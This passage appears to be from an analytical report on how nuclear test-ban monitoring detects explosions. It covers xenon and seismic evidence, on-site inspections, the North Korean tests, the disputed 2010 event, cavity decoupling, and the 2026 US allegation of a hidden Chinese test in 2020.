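The stations must be able to detect one millibecquerel of xenon-133 per cubic metre of air. A becquerel is one decay a second, so that is one decay every 17 minutes in each cubic metre, from about 650 atoms. A one-kiloton fission explosion makes roughly 10¹⁶ becquerels of xenon-133. If a thousandth of that escaped and none of it decayed on the way, it would still be detectable after mixing evenly through the lowest kilometre of air over an area the size of Canada.

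Reactors also release xenon, so detecting it does not prove an explosion. The proportions of the four isotopes help tell the sources apart. An explosion makes xenon almost instantly, while a power reactor runs for months, so the longer-lived xenon-131m accumulates in the fuel relative to the others. A high ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-131m therefore points to an explosion. Every ratio changes as the gas ages, so analysts plot two ratios against each other, which gives different tracks for gas from an explosion and gas from a power reactor.

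Factories that make medical isotopes are harder to exclude. They irradiate uranium for only a few days and then dissolve it, which releases recently formed xenon with isotope proportions much closer to those from an explosion. The largest have at times released about 10¹³ becquerels of xenon-133 in a day, as much as the leak in the example above. Some producers have pledged to aim for 5 × 10⁹ becquerels a day, a two-thousandth of that. Stations near such plants detect xenon so often that a modest additional amount from an explosion may not stand out. Often they detect only xenon-133, so there is no isotope ratio to examine.

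Analysts also use weather records to trace the air back to its source. For each sample, a computer model runs the winds in reverse and estimates how much gas from each place and time would have reached the station. This usually leaves a broad region and a span of several days, and the region may include both a test site and an isotope plant. If a seismic event provides a specific place and time, the model can calculate when gas from there should arrive. The two kinds of evidence together are much stronger than either alone, but linking them depends on the winds and on excluding other sources.

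Radioactive xenon can show that an explosion was nuclear only if the gas escapes from the ground. After an explosion deep in intact rock, the gas may stay in the cavity or seep up only weeks later, when falling air pressure draws it through cracks. By then most of the xenon has decayed. A careful tester can also try to prevent the leak. Stations found xenon after some North Korean tests but not after others, so the absence of xenon is not evidence that an explosion was chemical.

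### Inspecting the site

If the remote evidence is not enough, the treaty allows an international team to inspect the area on the ground. Floyd told Chernenko that for explosions too small for the IMS, governments would first have to rely on confidence-building measures and consultation, with inspection as a last resort.

Once the treaty is in force, any party may request an inspection based on IMS data, its own national technical means, or both. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours, and at least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. This voting requirement protects states from harassment, but the United States might have to reveal some of its intelligence to win the vote, since most American monitoring outside the IMS is classified, according to the National Research Council.

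The inspection area may cover at most 1,000 square kilometres. A circle of that size has a radius of about 18 kilometres, so the remote sensors must locate the event to within about that distance. Ringdal and colleagues estimated an error of about 10 kilometres for the Kara Sea event, which is within this limit. The error might exceed the limit for an event recorded by only one or two stations.

The team of up to 40 inspectors should arrive within six days of the request. The inspection can last up to 60 days from the council's approval, and the council can extend it by up to 70 days. The inspected state may close off small areas to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, within limits set by the protocol.

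The inspectors have to reduce 1,000 square kilometres to a spot they can examine closely. They begin by searching from the air and on foot for disturbed ground, vehicle tracks and signs of drilling, and by measuring gamma radiation. They also set out seismometers to detect aftershocks. Broken rock around an explosion cavity keeps cracking and settling for weeks. These tremors are too weak for distant stations to detect, but nearby instruments can locate them. Later the team may use radar, magnetic measurements and electrical currents to look for buried cables or a cavity. Drilling into the suspected cavity requires further approval from the council.

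To show that the explosion was nuclear, the inspectors draw gas from the soil and test it for xenon and argon-37. Neutrons from a nuclear explosion turn calcium in the surrounding rock into argon-37, which a chemical explosion cannot do. Nearly a third of the argon-37 remains after 60 days, when almost all the xenon-133 has decayed. Cosmic rays also create a little argon-37 in ordinary soil, so the inspectors have to find more than this natural amount.

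The CTBTO practises these searches in large field exercises. It held the third in late 2026, after exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. The exercise was scheduled in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November and was to involve about 250 people and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to CTBTO (2025). The planned search area was close to the full 1,000 square kilometres, according to Summers and Bramnik's *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)*. In a 2024 rehearsal in Hungary, 40 surrogate inspectors covered 382 square kilometres, according to Scoop's *High-level Visit Offers Behind The Scenes Look At CTBTO Build-Up Exercise* (2024).

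Experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part in the exercise in Namibia. Some played the inspectors, others the inspected state or the states that had asked for the inspection. The organisers wrote the scenario and planted the evidence, without using nuclear material. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) described the purpose as proving that the inspection system works when needed. Such an exercise can test whether a team finds the planted evidence, keeps its samples secure and copes with an uncooperative host. Because the organisers decide what there is to find, it cannot show how much evidence a real explosion of a few tons would leave.

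## What the North Korean tests showed

North Korea has announced six nuclear tests since 2006, all underground at Punggye-ri in the north-east of the country. No other state has announced one since 1998, so these six are the main evidence of how the IMS performs when a nuclear explosion occurs. Specialists disagree about whether North Korea carried out a much smaller, unannounced test in May 2010.

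| Test | Magnitude (mb) | Yield in kilotons | IMS stations that recorded it | Network in place | First automatic result | Radioactive xenon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3 to 1 | 22 | About 60% | Under 2 hours | Canada, after two weeks |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.52 | 1.2 to 4.6 | 61 | About 75% | 90 minutes | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 4 to 7 | 96 | Over 85% | Little more than an hour | Japan and Russia, after about 55 days |
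| 6 January 2016 | 4.85 | 3 to 10 | 77 | 88% of seismic stations | About an hour | Inconclusive |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 7 to 14 | Over 100 | About 90% | No exact time given | None reported |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 120 to 290 | 134 | 88% of seismic stations | About an hour | None |

All the figures except the yields come from CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* and its reports on the individual tests. The yield ranges combine published estimates with values calculated from CTBTO's magnitudes. The calculations use the formula for Kazakhstan, which has a constant of 4.45, and a variant with a constant of 4.25. The lower constant is a value for Novaya Zemlya that some seismologists have applied to North Korea.

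### The seismic record

The IMS detected all six tests, including the first in 2006, when the system was little more than half built. The seismic waves from that test were about five times as strong as those of a magnitude 3.4 event, the detection threshold that the National Research Council later gave for Asia. The 2006 test is evidence against Kyl's one-kiloton limit on detection, at least for a state that does not muffle its explosion.

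North Korea said six days beforehand that it would carry out the 2006 test. But in 2009 and 2013, the first monitoring results reached governments before North Korea announced that it had tested, so detection did not depend on its announcements.

The stations also located the explosions to within the 1,000 square kilometres allowed for an inspection, though only narrowly in 2006. According to CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013), the area of uncertainty shrank from 880 square kilometres in 2006 to 265 in 2009 and 181 in 2013. For the 2017 test it was 109.

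Identifying the events as explosions took longer than detecting them, usually a day or two. The 2009 signals looked like those of an explosion but had some earthquake-like traits, according to CTBTO's *Homing in on the event* (2009). The ratio of P to S waves has proved a reliable way to distinguish the two. William Walter and colleagues used it to separate all six explosions from natural earthquakes in the region, according to the Seismological Society of America.

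Smaller events at the site have been harder to identify. About eight and a half minutes after the 2017 explosion, the stations recorded a second event two magnitude units smaller, probably the collapse of the underground cavity. *Location and Identification of Seismic Events Around North Korean Nuclear Test Site* (Kim, Schaff and Richards, 2018) reports at least 12 more in the following months, with magnitudes from 2.3 to 3.6. Schaff told Inverse that others had misclassified about three small earthquakes at the site as explosions. Supporters of the treaty can point out that specialists corrected the errors, while opponents can point out that they happened at the best-studied test site of the past 20 years.

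Yield estimates are less certain than the locations, partly because they depend on burial depth. *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010* (De Geer, 2012) cites yields of 0.9 kilotons for the first test and 4.6 for the second, at depths of about 200 and 550 metres. These yields are higher than the formula gives, because it assumes a depth of about 120 × Y^(1/3) metres for a yield of Y kilotons, which is 200 metres for 4.6 kilotons. A standard correction lowers the magnitude by 0.79 times the logarithm of the ratio of actual to assumed depth. At 550 metres the reduction is 0.35 units, so the formula would give a yield of about 1.6 kilotons.

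The main uncertainty about the 2017 test was its magnitude. NORSAR's notice *Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* estimated the yield at 120 kilotons, based on a magnitude of 5.8. The *Preface to the Focus Section on North Korea's September 2017 Nuclear Test* reports that the CTBTO revised its first estimate from 5.8 to 6.1 and that the US Geological Survey announced 6.3. Each increase of 0.3 units multiplies the calculated yield by 2.5. Outsiders cannot calibrate the formula that converts magnitude to yield for Punggye-ri because they do not know the true yield of any test there, a problem the analyst Jeffrey Lewis raises in the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Claims Hydrogen Bomb Test*. This uncertainty hardly affects a zero-yield ban, but it makes judging what a state has gained from a test harder.

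### Xenon after each test

Some observers doubted at first that the 2006 explosion was nuclear, because it was so small. Xenon measurements settled the matter, although only 10 of the planned 40 noble gas stations were running, in test mode, and none was near North Korea. Two weeks after the explosion, the station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, measured a raised level of xenon-133. CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* reports that wind calculations matched a release from the test site.

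Detecting gas from the test looked more likely in 2009, when the network had 22 noble gas systems, some of them in neighbouring countries. CTBTO predicted that the first gas would arrive between 1 and 3 June. The stations detected none that could be attributed to the test, and no member state reported finding any with its own instruments. According to CTBTO's *Experts sure about nature of the DPRK event*, experts inferred from the winds and the low readings that less than a thousandth of the xenon had escaped.

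CTBTO considered whether North Korea had contained the gas from its second test by accident and said that no public data explained the containment. De Geer thought that nobody should have been surprised. North Korea had learned from the leak in 2006 and buried its second device much deeper, at 550 metres by the seismic estimates and possibly as much as 800. Supporters of the treaty had counted containment among the serious obstacles to secret testing, and their case is weaker because a country with only one earlier test achieved it, whether by luck or design.

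Because no xenon was detected, North Korea could in principle have imitated a nuclear test with chemical explosives. Paul Richards dismissed the idea at a conference in Vienna that June, because North Korea would have had to assemble several thousand tons of explosives unnoticed and fire them all at the same instant. His argument is convincing for several kilotons but not for small tests, which would take far less explosive to imitate. In 1998 scientists studying the region's geology fired chemical charges of one or two tons in north-eastern China, close to the North Korean border.

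An inspection could probably have confirmed the 2009 test. De Geer estimated that two weeks after a test, air at ground level might contain several thousand becquerels of xenon-133 per cubic metre, more than a million times the concentration an IMS station needs for detection. The amount might still be detectable up to four months later. This supports the argument that the treaty's inspections would be a useful addition.

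A month after the 2013 test, the stations had again found nothing. About 55 days after the test, when almost all the xenon-133 had decayed, Takasaki in Japan and Ussuriysk in Russia detected xenon. The gas may have seeped out late, or people working at the site may have released it, according to Scoop's *CTBTO Detects Radioactivity Consistent with Nuclear Test*. Lewis argues in The National Interest's *Did North Korea Conduct a Secret Nuclear Test in 2010?* (2015) that the signal would probably have been lost in the background if a medical isotope reactor planned for Busan, South Korea, had already been running.

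No later test produced a clear detection of radioactivity. After the fourth test, in January 2016, several readings could have come from the test or from other sources, and CTBTO's *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2016) calls them "not conclusive". CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016) reports no detection from the fifth test. Kalinowski, Liu and colleagues (2018) analysed a few elevated noble gas readings recorded at Ussuriysk in mid-October 2017, after the sixth test. But CTBTO stated in April 2018 that it had detected no radioactivity from that test.

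The IMS has confirmed only two of the six tests by their radioactivity, including the smallest but not the sixth, which was the largest. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) states that an explosion "can only be classified as nuclear once corresponding airborne radioactivity is detected". Under that rule, the sixth test still does not qualify as nuclear. Nobody doubts that it was, because North Korea said so and could hardly have put 100,000 tons of chemical explosives inside a mountain. A state secretly testing at a few tons would not announce it and could plausibly claim to have set off chemical explosives. On this point the record supports the treaty's opponents, who expected weak evidence to let a state deny a test.

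### The disputed test of May 2010

In early 2012 Lars-Erik De Geer, of the Swedish Defence Research Agency, claimed that North Korea had secretly carried out small nuclear tests. According to Scientific American's *Isotopes Hint at North Korean Nuclear Weapons Tests in 2010*, he claimed there were two, in April and May 2010, of 50 to 200 tons each. Later work concentrated on the alleged May test.

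Between 13 and 23 May 2010, four stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon or its decay products in air that had passed over North Korea a few days earlier. At Geojin, a South Korean station near the border, there was four times as much xenon-135 as xenon-133. This ratio halves about every ten hours, so a few days earlier it must have been around a hundred times higher. In a power reactor, the ratio is only 0.3 to 0.5.

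The stations at Okinawa and Ussuriysk collected barium-140 or its decay product, lanthanum-140, for the first time. The barium comes from xenon-140, a gas with a half-life of 13.6 seconds. Less than 5 per cent of it remains after one minute, so it must have escaped almost at once. Yet the stations found no iodine or tellurium, which a reactor accident would also have released. De Geer concluded that an underground explosion had pushed out the gas while the rock held back everything else. Swedish stations had twice recorded the same pattern after shallow underground tests.

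The barium could also be used to date the explosion, because it decays into lanthanum-140 and the ratio of lanthanum to barium rises predictably for about a week. From the first Okinawa sample, De Geer dated the explosion to 06:00 GMT on 11 May, with a margin of error of 30 hours earlier or 18 hours later.

De Geer's case is strong as a process of elimination, but it has weak points. The xenon ratio comes from a single sample taken at Geojin. A South Korean politician made the values public, and De Geer had to estimate their uncertainties. His second article, *Reinforced evidence of a low-yield nuclear test in North Korea* (2013), concedes that the dates from the xenon and the barium agreed only at the edges of their margins of error.

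Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012) looked for the explosion in recordings from Mudanjiang, a station in north-eastern China, using past North Korean tests as templates. They searched the five days that De Geer had first proposed and found nothing. They concluded that no explosion above about a ton had taken place near the test site on those days, unless something had muffled it. De Geer had assumed that stations outside the country could miss explosions of up to 50 tons, but general figures like this describe what a network can detect when analysts don't know what to look for. Schaff and his co-authors could set a much lower limit because they knew the place and the dates and had good templates.

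The limit does not disprove De Geer's claim. A 50-ton explosion muffled by a factor of 70, the figure Kyl used in 1999, would have looked like one of less than a ton. The test could also have taken place elsewhere in North Korea.

Three years later, Zhang and Wen, in *Seismological Evidence for a Low-Yield Nuclear Test on 12 May 2010*, reported a tiny event at 00:08:45 GMT on 12 May, about nine minutes after the period covered by the earlier search. They used Chinese stations 80 to 200 kilometres from the test site and combined the matches from several templates. They placed the event less than a kilometre from the 2009 test, gave it a magnitude of 1.44, and called it a nuclear explosion of 2.9 tons, plus or minus 0.8. To estimate the error in its position, they scaled down the recording of the 2013 test by a factor of about 15,000, added the background noise from 2010, and tried to locate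 the result.

The detection was real, since other stations had recorded the same signals, but the interpretation drew several objections. Two other seismologists, S. R. Ford and W. R. Walter, argued that template searches of IMS data should also have found an event at that location but did not. De Geer had also cited a North Korean announcement of success with nuclear fusion as support. 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) points out that the announcement came more than seven hours before the seismic event, and finds the satellite images of the site inconclusive.

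Kim, Richards and colleagues gave the most thorough reply in *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*. They obtained recordings from Dongbei, a temporary network in China near the border, and placed the event 4 to 10 kilometres south-west of the 2009 test. They considered the yield estimate far too precise. If the event was an explosion, they put its yield at about a ton, with an uncertainty of perhaps a factor of five.

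To test whether it was an explosion at all, they measured P/S ratios for 12 known earthquakes and 12 known explosions at Mudanjiang and calculated the formula that best separated the two groups:

D = −4.33 + 14.43r₁ − 16.77r₂ − 12.04r₃ + 45.91r₄

Here r₁ to r₄ are the logarithms of the P/S ratio at 6, 7, 8 and 9 hertz. A positive D indicates an explosion and a negative D an earthquake. If the ratio were the same at all four frequencies, an event would be classified as an explosion when its P wave was more than about 1.4 times as strong as its S wave. The formula classified all 24 events correctly, and its estimated error rate was 0.57 per cent. Applied to Dongbei recordings, it correctly identified the 2006 and 2009 tests as explosions and classified the 2010 event as an earthquake. A similar formula gave the same result for the ratios Zhang and Wen had published.

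Muffling would not explain this result, because a device at the centre of a cavity normally produces an even higher P/S ratio. A device placed off-centre might produce stronger S waves, but there is little evidence on this.

The low error rate applies only to Mudanjiang, which had no usable recording of the 2010 event because another signal obscured it. Kim and colleagues therefore had to assume that the formula also works at other stations. When they checked this with a second temporary network, the formula misclassified two explosions as earthquakes, the error that would hide a small nuclear test. They blamed poor recordings and uncertainty about what some of the events were. They called their conclusion preliminary and planned to repeat the analysis with reference events recorded by the Dongbei network itself.

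*Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence* (2025) followed this approach and reached the opposite conclusion, classifying the event as a small explosion within 2 kilometres of the 2009 test. It also found that P/S ratios differ from station to station, so each station needs its own standard. This addresses the main weakness of the earlier analysis, but a location so close to the 2009 test again raises Ford and Walter's question of why searches of IMS data with that test as a template found nothing.

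In 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015), Lewis judged the claim of a 2010 test reasonable but unproven, and that is still the fairest verdict. The radioactivity is hard to explain without a nuclear explosion. The seismic event adds little support while specialists using the same network disagree about its location and cause. An inspection soon afterwards could probably have settled the question.

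Supporters of the treaty can note that seismologists found an event with waves about 300 times weaker than those of the 2006 test, far below the official thresholds. But the seismologists found it years later, largely in data from outside the IMS, and the two temporary networks that recorded it closed in 2011. Opponents can say that a state may have broken the global moratorium and that nobody can prove it even a decade and a half later.

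### How far the evidence reaches

The IMS detected all six tests, but six is a small sample. A network that detected only 70 per cent of such tests would still detect six in a row about 12 per cent of the time. The strength of the signals is better evidence. Even the weakest was well above the threshold, which shows that the IMS can reliably detect an unmuffled explosion of about a kiloton or more at this site.

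The record cannot show how often the network misses a test, because it would not include an undeclared test that nobody detected. All six explosions took place at one site, so each provided a template for detecting the next. North Korea wanted the world to know about them, and there is no sign that it tried to muffle any. With the muffling that Kyl described, the 2006 explosion would have had a magnitude of about 2.2, far below the network's threshold for Asia. The tests therefore do not refute his argument about hidden explosions.

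The North Korean tests give some support to the claim that a state needs sizeable tests to develop advanced weapons. Their yields rose from about a kiloton in 2006 to more than 100 kilotons in 2017, and the IMS recorded every announced test. However, North Korea was not trying to hide its tests and had no reason to keep them small, so they do not show how small its tests could have been while still being enough to develop such weapons.

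The tests also lend some support to Lugar's objection that the treaty "has no teeth". The UN Security Council condemned the first test as a threat to international peace, but North Korea carried out five more. It has never signed the treaty, though, so its conduct is weak evidence of how a state that had accepted the ban would respond to being caught.

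## Whether a small test could be hidden

The North Korean tests don't show whether the IMS would detect a test that someone tried to hide. The best-known way to hide one is decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity. If the cavity reduces the apparent yield by a factor of 40, a 400-ton test looks like a 10-ton test. The Senate debated decoupling in 1999, but there was no specific public accusation until February 2026, when the United States said that China had carried out a decoupled test on 22 June 2020.

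### Why a cavity weakens the signal

In an ordinary underground test, rock or backfill fits tightly around the device. Seismologists call such an explosion tamped, or fully coupled. The blast vaporises the nearest rock, melts and crushes more of it, and pushes the rest outwards. The damage stops where the pressure has fallen enough for the rock to spring back instead of breaking. The waves that distant stations record start at this boundary, and they are stronger when the crushed zone is larger.

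In a large cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the wall, so it pushes on the rock much less strongly. If the wall only flexes, the surrounding rock moves far less than it would in a tamped explosion. The National Research Council's 2012 review, as quoted by the former State Department official Christopher Ford, says "most of the energy" goes into raising the pressure of the gas in the cavity. That gas then has to stay underground.

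The decoupling factor is the number by which the cavity divides the apparent yield. For small signals, where magnitude changes by one unit for each tenfold change in yield, a factor of 70 lowers the magnitude by about 1.8 units, and a factor of 20 to 40 lowers it by 1.3 to 1.6.

A single decoupling factor is a simplification, because a cavity weakens low-frequency waves more than high-frequency ones. Stations within about a thousand kilometres can record the high frequencies, and Kitov writes that the IMS relies on them to detect the weakest events, including explosions in cavities. Decoupling therefore hides an explosion less well from nearby stations than from distant ones.

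### The test record

American and Soviet physicists first worked out in theory how setting off an explosion in a cavity would weaken its seismic waves. In 1960 both countries tested the theory with chemical explosives, the Americans in salt and the Soviets in limestone. Near the explosions, the cavities reduced the strength of the waves by a factor of 20 or more.

The clearest nuclear evidence comes from two American tests in a salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi. The first, Salmon, was a tamped explosion of 5.3 kilotons in 1964 that left a cavity about 34 metres across. The second, Sterling, was a 380-ton explosion inside that cavity two years later. Its seismic waves were about 70 times weaker than those from a tamped explosion of the same size, so it looked like a test of about 5 tons. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that, according to the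 2012 review, this is the largest reduction on record.

Kyl used this factor when he said that 1,000 tons could look like 14. Lott also used it when he claimed that 70 kilotons could look like one, but that device would be about 180 times as powerful as Sterling. Keeping the pressure on the cavity wall as low as it was in Sterling would require about 180 times the volume, and nobody has built or tested a cavity like that. The measured factor is good evidence for tests of a few hundred tons in salt, but the evidence weakens as the yield rises.

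On 29 March 1976, the Soviet Union carried out its own nuclear test in a cavity, which an earlier explosion had left in salt at Azgir, in western Kazakhstan. Accounts differ on whether foreign stations recorded it. Kitov, who published a study of decoupled explosions with three colleagues in 1993, writes that the cavity hid the test from seismic stations outside the Soviet Union.

Sykes's work, by contrast, suggests that the cavity test at Azgir was recorded. In *Underground nuclear explosions at Azgir, Kazakhstan*, he recalculated the magnitudes of 17 explosions at the site, which he could not have done without recordings. The Soviet Union carried out 17 explosions there in all, so his list should include the cavity test.

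The likely strength of the signal also counts against Kitov's claim. The usual estimate of the yield is 8 to 10 kilotons. If no cavity has achieved a factor above 70, the test must have looked like one of at least 110 tons. Sykes's formula for explosions in salt at Azgir is

mb = 4.425 + 0.832 log₁₀(Y),

with Y in kilotons, which gives a magnitude of at least 3.6. By 1994 a single Norwegian station could detect magnitude 3.2 to 3.4 at Lop Nor, about twice as far away. Foreign stations therefore probably did record the Azgir test. Kitov may mean that nobody abroad recognised it for what it was at the time.

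Both of these tests were in salt, and cavities in hard rock should muffle an explosion less. According to Liang, the 2012 review gives an expected factor of 20 to 40 for hard rock. Kitov cites Soviet chemical explosions in limestone as evidence that long, tunnel-like cavities muffle an explosion by a factor of only about 5 to 10. The range for hard rock is less certain than Sterling's factor of 70, because it does not come from a comparable pair of nuclear tests.

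The American tunnel experiment of September 2026 may improve this evidence. According to Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment*, the experiment used explosives and radioactive tracers, and the Energy Department will use the data to check its models and refine the algorithms that detect nuclear explosions.

### Obstacles and replies

The cavities at Hattiesburg and Azgir were by-products of large nuclear explosions. A state that has accepted the ban cannot make one that way undetected, because an explosion the size of Salmon is far above every detection threshold. It might reuse an old cavity, but outsiders often know where those are. Sykes, Deng and Lyubomirskiy (1993), in *Accurate location of nuclear explosions at Azgir, Kazakhstan, from satellite images*, recognised many of the Azgir explosion sites on an image taken in 1988, nine years after the last test there, and could locate them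 to within 60 metres. Azgir also now belongs to Kazakhstan, which has ratified the treaty.

A state without an old cavity has to dig one. Digging one as large as Sterling's would mean removing about 20,000 cubic metres of rock, and satellites may see where the rock goes. But the state has to hide only the purpose of the digging, which is much easier than hiding the digging itself. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) reports that satellite images have shown three tunnels and 30-metre drilling rigs at Lop Nor. One analyst thinks two recent shafts there are most likely for nuclear tests, but the images cannot confirm this. SWP's *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an assessment from a Berlin research institute, notes that similar construction is visible at the American and Russian test sites.

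Containing the gas is a more serious obstacle. Kitov argues that vaporised material may seep through cracks in hard rock, so a test that seismometers missed would still be "easily detected". He thinks a tester can be sure of full containment only under thick, impermeable layers of salt, and suggests searching such areas with the template method.

He is too confident about leaks, because the stations detected no xenon that could be attributed to North Korea's tests of 2009 and 2017. Those were presumably tamped explosions, though, and a tamped explosion compresses the surrounding rock, which helps to seal it. A cavity explosion leaves hot gas under pressure behind a wall that it has hardly compressed, so it may be more likely to leak.

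A very small test also produces less radioactive gas that could escape. Ten tons of fission yield produces about 10¹⁴ becquerels of xenon-133, a hundredth of the amount from one kiloton. If a tenth of the xenon from a ten-ton test escaped, the release would equal what the largest medical isotope factories have at times released in a day. A station far downwind could easily miss it, or analysts could easily attribute it to a factory.

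The 2012 review, in the passage Liang quotes, emphasised the obstacle that the tester cannot know in advance how well the cavity will work. Suppose a state plans a 200-ton test and expects the cavity to reduce the signal by a factor of 40, making the test look like one of 5 tons. If the cavity achieves only a factor of 10 and the device releases twice the planned energy, the test will look like one of 40 tons.

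Weapon designers sometimes misjudge yields. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by Rodgers and Bermudez, describes a 1957 American safety test, Coulomb-C, that unexpectedly released the equivalent of 500 tons of TNT and forced people to leave part of the Nevada site.

Ford replies that decoupling has been a known and workable method for decades. He points out that the yields American officials say China has planned, in the hundreds of tons, are about the size of Sterling, where the factor of 70 was measured. He also guesses that a heavy steel vessel inside the cavity might weaken the signal further, but he cites no measurement. His comparison with Sterling is fair on yield but not on geology, because Sterling was fired in salt and, according to Liang, China carried out its known underground tests at Lop Nor in granite or other rock.

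The National Research Council puts the seismic detection threshold for Asia at 90 to 220 tons for an unmuffled test. If a state decoupled the explosion in a hard-rock cavity that reduced the signal by a factor of 20 to 40, the same seismic network could miss tests of roughly 2 to 9 kilotons. The National Academy of Sciences' 2002 committee thought that a state could not confidently hide a test larger than one or two kilotons, partly because it would also have to contain the gas and conceal the digging.

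American instruments can detect smaller explosions near known test sites, where the Council put their threshold at about 5 tons. Multiplying this by the same factors gives 100 to 200 tons. Opponents of the treaty can therefore reasonably say that a competent state could hide a test of about 100 tons, and perhaps a larger one at an unexpected place, but the evidence doesn't support Lott's figure of 70 kilotons.

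### Other ways to hide a test

The smallest experiments can take place inside a steel vessel. Ford cites an account of Soviet vessels, known as Kolba, that could contain the energy of up to 50 kilograms of TNT, including both the chemical explosive and any fission. This is enough for some hydronuclear tests, and seismic stations could not be expected to detect one. But vessels cannot hide much larger explosions. The Manhattan Project built a 214-ton vessel called Jumbo in 1945 in case its first device failed, and Ford writes that a yield of 100 to 300 tons would probably have blown it apart.

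The other method the 2002 committee took seriously was to set off a nuclear device at the same time and place as a large mining blast. The mine would provide an innocent explanation for the signal, the digging and the explosives. However, mines usually fire their charges in sequence, so the blast produces weak waves for its size and a single large explosion inside it may stand out. The method would therefore suit only a small or decoupled test, in a place where large blasts are routine.

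A state might also wait for a large earthquake to mask its test, since one can temporarily raise the detection threshold by a magnitude unit or more. But nobody can predict the earthquake, so the device and the measuring equipment would have to be kept ready for months. Stations close to the test site might still separate the two signals.

Kyl's test on a barge would rely on anonymity instead, because the network would very likely record it.

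### The accusation against China

Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February 2026 that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and used decoupling to hide them. He named one date, 22 June 2020. According to Liang, the United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. China's foreign ministry called the charge "completely groundless" and accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

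On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented the seismic evidence. The IMS station at Makanchi, in eastern Kazakhstan, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 GMT. Yeaw placed it at Lop Nor, about 720 kilometres from the station. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He said the data fitted neither a mining blast nor an earthquake.

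The CTBTO had said on 6 February that the IMS had detected nothing that day consistent with a nuclear test explosion. Eleven days later it announced the two very small events, 12 seconds apart. In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, Osugi (2026) finds it unclear why the organisation had not mentioned them at first. But the two statements are compatible, because an event too small to interpret is not evidence of a nuclear test.

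### Where the signals came from

The CTBTO located one event near 40.65° N, 89.22° E and the other near 41.08° N, 89.63° E, about 60 kilometres apart, but published no margins of error. Osugi puts both locations well over 100 kilometres from the Lop Nor test site. Taken at face value, they contradict Yeaw on two points, because they indicate two events rather than one and neither was at the test site.

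The locations are probably much less certain than they look. NORSAR, which found a signal from the region in its own analysis, warned that it could not locate the source precisely. Its head of seismology, Ben Dando, said that only one station had recorded the signal. A single station with many sensors estimates the direction of the source from the order in which the wave reaches the sensors, and the distance from the time between the arrivals of the P and S waves.

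The CTBTO's two points lie about 865 and 880 kilometres from Makanchi, in directions less than four degrees apart. A modest error in direction could therefore account for nearly all of the gap between them, and both signals may have come from the same place. In a post quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, the seismologist Steven Gibbons found that the signals arrived from a similar direction, but he had not yet reached a conclusion about their cause.

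Both points are also about 150 kilometres farther from Makanchi than the 720 kilometres Yeaw gave. The overlapping signals might explain much of the difference. The gap between P and S waves grows by about one second for every 10 or 11 kilometres, so an analyst who matched an S wave with a P wave that arrived 12 seconds before the correct one would place the event about 130 kilometres too far away. This is only a possibility, since the CTBTO has not explained how it calculated the locations.

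### An explosion, a collapse or an earthquake

Yeaw spoke of a single explosion, but there were two signals. SWP suggests that the second came from the collapse of the cavity created by the explosion. Science also mentions this possibility, but adds that two closely spaced tremors can be earthquakes.

The collapse theory has two weaknesses. The American government's chart lines up one signal with the first waves of known earthquakes, and Gibbons noticed that the extra signal arrives about 10 seconds earlier. If the chart has identified the explosion correctly, the extra signal came before the explosion and so cannot be the collapse it caused. A cavity also muffles best if its wall survives, so one that collapsed within 12 seconds had probably not worked as well as the factors SWP uses would require.

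NORSAR found that the P waves were strong relative to the S waves, as they would be in an explosion. It cautioned that natural earthquakes can show the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them, and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. NPR quotes Dando as saying he saw no "really strong conclusive evidence". This reading is more cautious than Yeaw's, although it seems to be based on largely the same recording.

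Comparison with known tests offers limited help in identifying the June 2020 event because the tests were much stronger. The ten documented tests at Lop Nor between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026), and even the weakest produced waves about 140 times as strong as those of the June 2020 event. The 2022 earthquake near Lop Nor produced waves about 110 times as strong as that event's, so Gibbons and colleagues could compare its waveforms at stations in central Asia with those of past earthquakes and nuclear tests. They found that the waveforms were more like those of the earthquakes.

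Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, told Science that a chemical explosion of "only a few to several tons" could have caused the signal. He saw nothing in the published data that was unique to an explosion, to a nuclear device or to the Chinese test site. A chemical explosion of that size would be legal and far too small to fall under the treaty's voluntary reporting scheme.

### Searches for further evidence

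Kitov searched IMS data with templates and found 12 small events in the wider region on 22 June 2020. He does not say what caused any of them or whether any happened at 09:18, and he does not discuss the pair of signals. He had taken the date from news reports and did not know which time zone they meant, so he also processed the days before and after.

He did find roughly one event every 80 minutes during the busy hours from 06:00 to 15:00, which include the time of the alleged test. A small event that afternoon is therefore unremarkable for the region as a whole. But the search area was about 750 kilometres across, and much of the activity was near two of its corners, so this rate does not show how often such events happen close to the test site.

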